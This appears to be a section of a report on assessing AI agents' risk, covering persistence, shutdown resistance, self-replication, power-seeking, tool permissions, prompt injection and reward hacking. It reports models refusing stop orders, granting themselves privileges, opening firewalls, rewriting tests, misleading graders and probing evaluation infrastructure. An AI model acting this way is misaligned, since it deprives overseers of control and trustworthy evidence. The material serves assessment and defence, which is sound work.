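These figures still do not isolate persistence, because Grok 4 Fast may have quit tasks that it could not have done anyway. A better test would temporarily block tasks that the assessor already knows the system can do. For example, a server might refuse the first ten connections and accept the eleventh. The number of attempts would then measure persistence with the difficulty held constant.

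### Continuing through shutdown, resets and copying

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the best-known shutdown test, an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. Models worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they were told that the next use of the command would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be hard to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some systems may resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results from twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

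A model can also refuse to stop for an innocent reason, such as doubt that the order is genuine. Partway through some SysAdmin runs, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert that ordered the model to abandon its task and included a code from the model's opening instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and demanded a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60% and 70% of the alerts, arguing that an attacker must have copied the code because the alert arrived as a user message rather than a system message. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message during a conversation.

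Those refusal rates are high, but an agent that obeyed any message containing the right code would be easy to hijack. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell the agent in advance which channel carries genuine stop orders, then send the order through that channel. Until someone runs that test, a risk profile should treat the rates as a practical problem for the operator, who may need the agent to stop, and not as proof that the models value their own survival.

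Neither experiment covers an agent that resumes only because its harness restarts it. An assessor can check for this by stopping the process from outside and watching whether it restarts over the next day.

A model's ability to copy itself needs a separate test. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, which divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing them on other machines and keeping them running there. The five models tested could do many of these parts but struggled to set up copies that would last. More capable models have appeared since, so the result is a weak guide to current systems. RepliBench also measures only capability, so it doesn't show how likely a model is to try to copy itself.

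### Why a long pursuit might lead to gathering resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an earlier version of Carlsmith's premise that power helps with almost any objective. His example is a chess-playing robot. It would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off, and a reason to take over more computers, because they would help it search for better moves. Nobody would need to program either aim, because both follow from the goal of winning at chess.

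The argument is stronger for long tasks. Suppose an agent processes one file an hour and could spend three hours getting access to a second computer, after which it would process two an hour. Over T hours it can finish T files with one computer or 2(T − 3) with two, so the second computer helps only if the job lasts more than six hours. Over a week, it raises the total from 168 files to 330. An agent that plans over a week therefore has a reason to acquire resources, while an equally skilled agent with a two-hour job does not.

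In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of Omohundro's claim. They describe the world as a finite set of states. A reward function assigns each state a value, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. If one choice leaves open all the outcomes that another does, apart from a relabelling of the states, and also leaves open others, then in a precise sense, optimal policies for most reward functions prefer the first choice.

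For example, suppose shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the best under a randomly chosen reward function, an optimal agent avoids shutdown three quarters of the time. The main results about final outcomes like these assume that the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present. An agent that cared only about its next step might have no use for options that become available later.

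The theorem concerns optimal behaviour in a simplified world that the agent can observe completely, so it does not show that trained systems will seek power. Trained models are far from optimal and see only part of their surroundings. The word "most" in the theorem also refers to possible reward functions, and developers do not pick a model's goals at random from these. Training could strongly favour models that stop when someone asks, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often it will. Azarm and colleagues cite the theorem for the claim that capable goal-directed systems "will naturally seek power", which is stronger than what it proves. The theorem is still a good reason for assessors to look for power-seeking, especially in agents that plan far ahead.

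### Testing for power-seeking in practice

SysAdmin tests for power-seeking in routine work. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task requires. Each task has an acceptable solution but also offers a chance to gain something extra. For instance, a model that has to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself full administrative rights.

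An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the commands and accompanying reasoning in every run. It flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40. After this review, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accounted for about 22 of the 40 confirmed cases. Azarm and colleagues think hallucination explains some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour. The model could see the names of later tasks in its instructions and sometimes started on them without being asked, guessing what they involved.

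Power-seeking was more common in longer attempts. The rate was 8.7% in attempts of 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% in attempts of five turns or fewer. The pattern held after controlling for the task, but within individual models it was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. It also does not establish that persistence causes power-seeking, because a model that runs into difficulty will both take more turns and have more reason to look for another way to complete the task.

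Critics of such experiments object that the prompt produces the result. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down, so a model that reads a threat of termination may be continuing one of those stories. SysAdmin shows how readily models follow explicit instructions. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals, the judge flagged all 40 runs. This check showed that the judge could recognise blatant power-seeking, but it is not evidence that the model would seek power unprompted.

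The objection is weaker against the main results, because two of the four versions of the instructions contained no threat. The other two included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and this warning did not raise the average. The uncorrected rate was 1.0% with the warning alone and 2.0% with neither the warning nor a notice that people would review the work for shortcuts.

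The warning did change what Opus 4.6 did. When its pass rate was 69%, it wrote that it would go back and fix earlier tasks to get above 70%. The researchers count this as self-preservation. It could equally be a sensible response to instructions that set 70% as the minimum, and the model did it openly. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could keep the 70% target and replace termination with a harmless consequence, such as a note in a log.

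The study's reported rates may be too low. The researchers tuned the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice. They also checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had cleared and assumed that the rest were harmless too. The results suggest that power-seeking was rare in short, ordinary administrative work, but nobody seems to have tested for it to the same standard over weeks of operation.

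### Signs of a bad measurement

A limit on tokens or turns can hide persistence. If a test stops after 25 turns, an agent that would have tried for 200 looks the same as one that was about to give up. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that runs of ten tasks with 25 turns each may be too short for power-seeking to emerge. METR checks whether each model had a large enough token budget before publishing its horizon. Any assessor can count how many runs ended at the limit, double the limit and see whether the results change. Assessors also need a separate count of runs that ended because the test computer crashed, since otherwise the agent will seem to have given up.

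Impossible tasks distort the measurement in the opposite direction. When an agent has no honest way to succeed and no way to report that, it can only stop, continue uselessly or break a rule. In one SysAdmin run, after permission errors prevented Gemini 2.5 Pro from diagnosing a network fault, it created a firewall policy that accepted all traffic. Such results are useful because real systems also fail in ways that leave an agent stuck. But a rate of rule-breaking that comes mostly from impossible tasks will overstate how often an agent breaks rules in normal use.

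Assessors can avoid this by including an explicit option to report a task as impossible, and by pairing each blocked task with a solvable version. An agent is reacting to the obstacle if it breaks rules only in the blocked version, but not if it breaks them in both. Task order also matters, because an agent that remembers earlier failures may behave differently on the next task. SysAdmin used the same tasks in the same order every time, so it cannot separate the effect of a hard task from the effect of earlier failures.

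## Assessing tools, access and permissions

An agent can affect only what it can reach through its tools, its accounts and the people around it, however long it persists. The configuration lists most of this access, so the hard part of the assessment is finding undocumented routes.

### How a model acts through a tool

A model acts by writing requests that the harness carries out. Suppose someone asks an email assistant to tell a colleague, Dana, that a meeting has moved to three o'clock.

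1. The harness gives the model the request, along with a list of available tools and the details that each one needs.
2. The model writes a tool request in a fixed format, giving the name of the email tool, Dana's address and the message. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
3. The harness checks the tool request against its rules. It may go ahead, refuse, or ask the user for approval.
4. The harness contacts the mail service and presents the credential for the owner's account. The service accepts it and sends the message.
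5. The harness adds the result, such as a confirmation or an error, to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another request or replies to the user.

The mail service checks that the credential is valid, but it cannot check whether the owner wanted this particular message sent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also says that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take. If the credential also allows deletion, the harness's own check may be the only thing that stops the agent from deleting messages.

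Tool results carry a different risk because they often contain text written by strangers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source, since they receive everything as one sequence of tokens. An assistant may therefore obey an incoming email that tells it to forward private messages as readily as it would obey its owner. Willison named this problem prompt injection.

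### Affordances and permissions

The *Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix and colleagues focuses on a system's surroundings because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, and at what level. Operators can limit what a system can reach without settling that question. The playbook distinguishes affordances, which the surroundings offer, from permissions, which authorise their use. For example, a system that can open a social media site but is not allowed to publish there has the affordance without the permission. The access rating in a risk profile has to cover both.

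The playbook adds deployment context, which combines the task with the environment where the system performs it. An army might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both systems operate in the same environment, but only the second has a high-stakes context.

| Component | What it covers | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The task and its environment | Decide whether the context is high-stakes. Trace how a failure could spread to connected systems, including those without AI. |
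| Affordances | Resources and opportunities for affecting the world | Ask whether the task needs each one. Work out every action it would allow, and narrow it with permissions. Consider whether the system could persuade a user to grant more. |
| Permissions | Authorisations to use the affordances | Cut each to the minimum the task needs. Weigh the benefits of broader permissions against the loss of human oversight. Consider whether the system could persuade a user to grant more. |

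A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and could escalate before people had time to respond. Stix and colleagues suggest critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as candidates. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the safeguards. They also recommend repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes.

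Their worked example is an assistant that summarises and answers email. Its proposed affordances are the mail system, the user's calendar, the internet and the user's files, and its proposed permissions are to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. The assistant does not need the internet to answer email. It also does not need to delete anything, because archiving tidies an inbox just as well. Yue's lost emails would have been recoverable if they had been archived instead. The remaining access could be narrowed by showing the assistant only which hours are free in the calendar and letting it attach files only from a folder that the user fills.

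Yue's case also shows why an assessor should record how each permission is enforced. Yue told the agent to confirm before acting, but the account it was using could still delete messages. An instruction to a model is much weaker than a rule in the harness, which is in turn weaker than a credential that doesn't permit deletion. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that no agent, however capable it becomes, can misuse a credential that the operator never issued. But this protection fails if the agent can find another credential that permits the same action.

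Stix and colleagues expect their scheme to become harder to apply. Restrictions make a system less useful, so operators will face growing pressure to relax them as models improve. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant more access, or get around the restrictions in ways nobody can yet foresee.

### Listing what a system can reach

An assessor can start with the direct tools, and the profile should record what each one can read, what it can change, whose account it uses and who has to approve its actions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the agent. It also separates narrow tools from general-purpose ones. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, whereas a web browser can do almost anything that a person can do on a website. A list of tool names is not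 enough. In one of Stein's examples, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right credential. Removing the dedicated tool would leave the other two routes open.

The next task is to identify what each agent can reach indirectly, through shared services, other agents and people. If an agent can edit only one spreadsheet, but the payroll system reads salaries from it, the agent can change what people earn without access to the payroll system itself. Agents can also combine their permissions. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, together they can send the records out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across a whole organisation before deployment, because checking agents one at a time may miss them.

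In a case Willison recorded in 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed how data could be stolen indirectly through Google's coding tool Antigravity. Hidden text on a web page led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's files, and a second agent that could browse the web then sent them out.

Any list of routes is probably incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found routes to Hugging Face that the designers of their evaluation had not intended. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down after that summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. An assessor should therefore compare the list with logs of what the agent contacted.

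Finally, the assessor should mark every irreversible action, such as paying a stranger or deleting the only copy of a file. Disclosure is easy to overlook, because reading a confidential document changes nothing and sending a web request may look routine. But if the request includes the document's contents, nobody can undo the disclosure. The assessor therefore has to consider sequences of actions as well as single ones.

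### A coding assistant that can only install packages

Suppose a coding assistant runs on a developer's laptop, and its settings show one permission, to install packages. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers publish for others to reuse. The permission looks harmless, as if it only let the assistant fetch reference material.

But installing a package often means running part of it straight away. The assistant's one permission therefore lets it run programs written by strangers, normally with the developer's access. If the developer's account can open the company's source code and stored passwords, so can those programs. The download also needs a network connection, which may be able to carry data out as well as in.

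Installing a package can also have indirect effects that reach beyond the laptop. A package usually brings in others that the assistant did not ask for. If the company's machines share a store of downloaded packages, a bad one could reach colleagues who have never used the assistant. It could also become part of the company's product and reach customers. Uninstalling the package would remove its files from the laptop, but would not recover a stolen password or withdraw a product update that customers had already installed.

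The developer could keep the permission but remove most of this access by running the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds no passwords and that the developer deletes after each job. The sandbox's only network connection would be to a company server, and the assistant could install only packages from that server that the company had already checked. The remaining risk would come mainly from flaws the check missed and from people running the finished code elsewhere. The model and the wording of its permission would be the same in both set-ups, but a risk profile should rate access as high on the laptop and low in the sandbox.

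### Two rules about dangerous combinations

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending out private data just by placing instructions where the agent will read them. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the agent's way to send data out.

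Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should operate only under supervision, such as by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property includes changing things, which Willison's does not, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to destroy data rather than steal it. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, by working in a test environment without real data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

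Both rules are based on an interaction between risks, since the harm from untrusted content depends on what else the agent can reach. They are also more dependable than filters for malicious text. Willison notes that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts.

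The coding assistant on the laptop breaks both rules with its single permission, because packages are untrusted content, the laptop holds private data and the network provides a way to send that data out. An assessor would miss this if the installation tool's label mentioned only installing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) identifies this weakness in automatic checks of the Rule of Two, which will allow the forbidden combination if someone wrongly labels a tool as having no external channel.

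Meta's rule also applies to one session at a time. An agent could save notes from an untrusted web page and read them in a later session that has access to private data, and each session would appear to comply. The assessor therefore has to count what each session receives from memory and from other agents.

A larger gap is that both rules assume an outside attacker. Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that reads only trusted data but can change production systems, which run a company's live services. This agent complies with the rule but could still wreck those systems by mistake, and a misaligned agent would not need malicious instructions to wreck them. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. An assessor can use the rules to reject a dangerous design, but compliance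 is weak evidence that a design is safe.

### How much access deployed agents have

Agents are gaining tools that can take action. Stein classified 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65%, and the share that went to general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. The number of MCP servers (the programs that supply the tools) able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because Stein could not see whether agents called the tools and had to count each download of a server as one use of every tool on it.

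Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call in isolation, so the study could not detect harm from a sequence of calls that each looked harmless.

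Human approval also tends to weaken as users gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still watching. According to Willison, Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a model decides which actions to approve.

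Users cannot always tell what they have permitted. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without the approval that ChatGPT required elsewhere. Claude sometimes approved its own actions when set to "Needs approval", and in one case it created an email draft without asking. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, did not let users withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. These details may already be out of date because the products change quickly, but an assessor should still test permissions in practice and not rely on the settings page.

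Public documentation is a poor substitute for such tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents. It found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for nine. Four agents could run autonomously but had no documented way for a user to stop them, and some business platforms offered only a switch that stopped every agent at once. Some of these products may have safeguards that their developers never described, but a customer cannot tell from the documents.

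### Systems that only produce text

Even if an operator removes every tool, a system can still cause harm through its readers, who can act, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots often cause harm in this way, for example when someone runs malicious code that a model has written. Stein comes close to treating systems without tools as having no access, writing that agents limited to reasoning tools can deceive users "but not act themselves". Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments, so a system could also affect what its readers decide to do.

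A reader still provides some protection that a tool does not, because a person can hesitate, ask a colleague or refuse, but how much depends on the reader's habits. A programmer who pastes a chatbot's code into a live system without reading it gives the chatbot nearly as much access as an agent that edits the system directly, while a novelist who asks the same chatbot for plot ideas gives it almost none. For a text-only system, the entry for access should therefore record who reads the output, what they have the power to do, and how carefully they check the output before acting on it.

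## Assessing whether a system manipulates its feedback

An assessor rates capability, persistence and access from test scores, logs and the judgement of people who read the output. Feedback manipulation differs from the other properties because it can corrupt that evidence. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and someone who reads the transcripts finds that it cheated on 20 of the 80. An assessor who never reads the transcripts will record a success rate of 80%. The agent's success rate without cheating is between 60% and 80%, since it might have solved some of those 20 tasks properly if it had tried.

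A system can also manipulate its feedback to look less capable than it is. A low score wins approval on a test of dangerous abilities, so a system seeking approval would do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that monitoring during internal use found no sandbagging. Inflated scores are a more immediate problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

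### Three levels of manipulation

Evaluators can sort incidents by how closely they involve the grading process. At the lowest level, the system exploits a loose specification without interfering with the grader. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found models writing programs that recognised a test's specific inputs and returned the expected answers. A system can also search for an existing answer instead of working one out. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) recorded coding agents searching for a later version of a project that already contained the bug fix.

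At the middle level, the system flatters or misleads whoever grades it. Language models tend to agree with their users' views, which *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) attributes to training on work that human evaluators prefer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of misleading a grader. Claude Fable 5.2 slightly misstated the numbers in its code, and the difference changed what the code did. An AI grader had marked these runs as cheating, but the model's account was so convincing that peralice, who at first only skimmed the runs, suspected a bug in the grader.

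At the highest level, the system alters the grading itself, which is reward tampering. When Claude models cheated on the software tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, they mostly did so by rewriting tests they had been told not to change. AISI describes a more alarming incident, in which its staff had accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that no model could solve it. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against weaker defences. The model may have been trying to get the answer rather than change its score, in which case the incident belongs at the lowest level.

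The levels therefore do not measure harm. An agent that rewrites a test in a disposable sandbox harms nobody, but the searches that Gui recorded could reach passwords and other projects if an agent ran them on a developer's computer.

### Why an agent might change its own score

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal account of the incentive to tamper. They separate the reward that the designers intend from the reward that the agent receives:

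intended reward at time t = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

observed reward at time t = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world, Θ* is the scoring rule the designers intend, and Θₜ is the rule in force at that moment. A standard agent chooses actions to maximise its expected total observed reward. If its actions can change Θₜ, it can raise that total by tampering with the rule as well as by doing the task. One exception is a rule that already gives the maximum reward in every state, since no change could increase the reward.

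Their example is an agent that pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, not rocks, but the reward rule mistakenly rewards rocks instead at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the rule. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1.

Suppose the agent can collect one diamond and two rocks. After the user's correction, the most it can receive per time step is 1, for the diamond alone. If it avoids the user and keeps the faulty rule, it can get 2 for the rocks. If it sets both rewards to +1, it can get 3 by collecting everything, although that result is worth −1 under the designers' rule.

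Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering when an agent corrupts the information the rule receives, so their definition would include some of the deception at the middle level.

Under certain assumptions, an agent has no incentive to switch to a more generous reward rule if it judges all its plans by the rule in force now. But if this agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to avoid being corrected. In one example, it dodges the user and gathers rocks, while a version that ignores the effect of future corrections lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds. These designs are for agents that plan by scoring imagined futures, so they do not carry over directly to language models.

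Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it gets. Suppose people send a large reward when something about the world pleases them. The agent can conclude that its goal is to bring about whatever pleased them, or that its goal is the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second conclusion, because every reward it has seen fits both. It therefore has a reason to take control of the reward signal and find out. The argument rests on six assumptions:

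1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the goal of controlling the signal.
4. Experimenting to find out which goal is right costs little by the standards of either goal.
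5. If no theoretical argument could rule an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen later wrote that under these assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term would cause everyone to die. The third assumption is the easiest to doubt for language models, because they learn much about what people want from human text before they receive any reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the fifth assumption fails for a system that can take only restricted actions, though an internet connection could make it hold again.

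### Does reward become the goal?

Both arguments concern agents that maximise reward by definition. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, doubts that training on reward produces such agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can do only one. Reward shapes a model's behaviour during training, but the model need not want the reward or even represent it. A model rewarded for passing tests might acquire a habit of careful work, or of looking for shortcuts when a problem is hard, without caring about the score.

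Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that directly reinforce whatever behaviour earned reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes the writer gwern's objection that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models also complicate Turner's argument because they learn about rewards and scoring before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about how to please a grader, and that reasoning earns reward, training can strengthen it.

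In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering users about their politics to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model sometimes rewrote the code without being trained to, so milder gaming can generalise to tampering. But it did this in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, and an agent whose main goal was reward would have done it far more often. The model is now old, so the rate is mostly of historical interest.

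The disagreement affects which tests an assessor should run. If cheating is a habit, it should appear mainly in situations that resemble training, such as coding tasks with automatic tests. If the model pursues reward for its own sake, it should cheat wherever it can influence a score, including in unfamiliar work. The model's written reasoning may not show which explanation is right, because a phrase like "to get a higher score" can be shorthand for doing well.

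### What learning to cheat does to a model

Training that rewards cheating can also change how a model behaves when no score is involved. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time.

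Inoculation prompting changes one line of the training instructions to present reward hacking as acceptable. With this change, the model still cheated nearly all the time, but its other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The usual explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be the kind of system that breaks rules only if the cheating goes against its instructions.

Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to pass them dishonestly. They then tested it in other scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for a regulatory violation. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also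 learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

They also tried to produce the same protection in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect it. Instilling good values first may not help much either, since *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training a model's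 character did not stop it from learning to reward hack.

Inoculation can also hide misalignment from an assessor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Similar wording could trigger the misbehavior even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. The experiments were small and used example answers instead of reinforcement learning, and the effect was weaker when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning. Even so, anyone testing an inoculated model should ask the developer for the wording of the inoculation prompt and include prompts that resemble it.

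### How often current models cheat

AISI measured how often five models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, which require a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment without breaking the rules. An AI monitor read the full record of each run. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

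More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a lot. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend, but the results show that an assessor cannot infer a model's cheating rate from its capability rating.

Task difficulty has a clearer effect. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each, and removed every copy of the answer from the environment. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Gui identified them from the commands the models ran, and some could have been for ordinary reference material, so the results may overstate cheating a little. They still fit what METR saw when it made a programming task harder for Opus 4.6.

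Other agents can make an even larger difference. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, giving them programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

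An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped more than rejecting cheats did, though much less once the record contained an accepted cheat. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An assessor who tests an agent alone may therefore badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

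The table shows how much a model's cheating rate can change with the test conditions. Its figures for Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for that model.

| Model | Test | Change in conditions | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Impossible coding puzzles (Zhong and colleagues) | Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests | 92% | 1% |
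| GPT-5 | Impossible software repairs (Zhong and colleagues) | An option to hand the task to a person | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Instructions against hacking | 37.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Problems with a faulty test (Vaid) | One accepted cheat in the shared record | 44% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | A task that tempts the model to cheat (peralice) | A line saying that the environment measures behaviour | 34% | 7% |

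Most of these changes are larger than the differences between the models AISI tested. A single percentage in a risk profile would therefore be misleading. The entry should give the rate at each of the three levels, along with the instructions, the task difficulty and whether other agents were present. It should also count failed attempts, because a model that tried to alter its score and failed may succeed in a less secure environment.

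### Checks for cheating and how they fail

Impossible tasks give the clearest evidence that a system manipulates its feedback. Zhong and colleagues took existing coding problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, for instance by expecting 3 where the right answer was 2. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass had to involve a violation, whatever the model's intentions. When they altered a single expected result in each task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs but only 2.9% of the shorter puzzles. The method counts only successful cheats, so it scores a model that tries to cheat and fails the same as one that never tries.

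A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a related result in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Until developers measure that, a low cheating rate on an obvious test is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

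A held-out grader is harder to game because the agent never sees it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, then runs hidden tests that combine those features as a real user would. An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 28 points, and the paper treats this gap as the amount of reward hacking. Every frontier agent tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained, and they were larger for smaller models.

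A weak but honest programmer could also write features that work separately but fail together, and smaller models are generally weaker programmers. Someone has to read the code to find out whether the agent wrote it to satisfy the tests or made mistakes. Hiding tests can also lower honest performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid theirs, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read but not change the tests restored honest performance but still left some ways to cheat.

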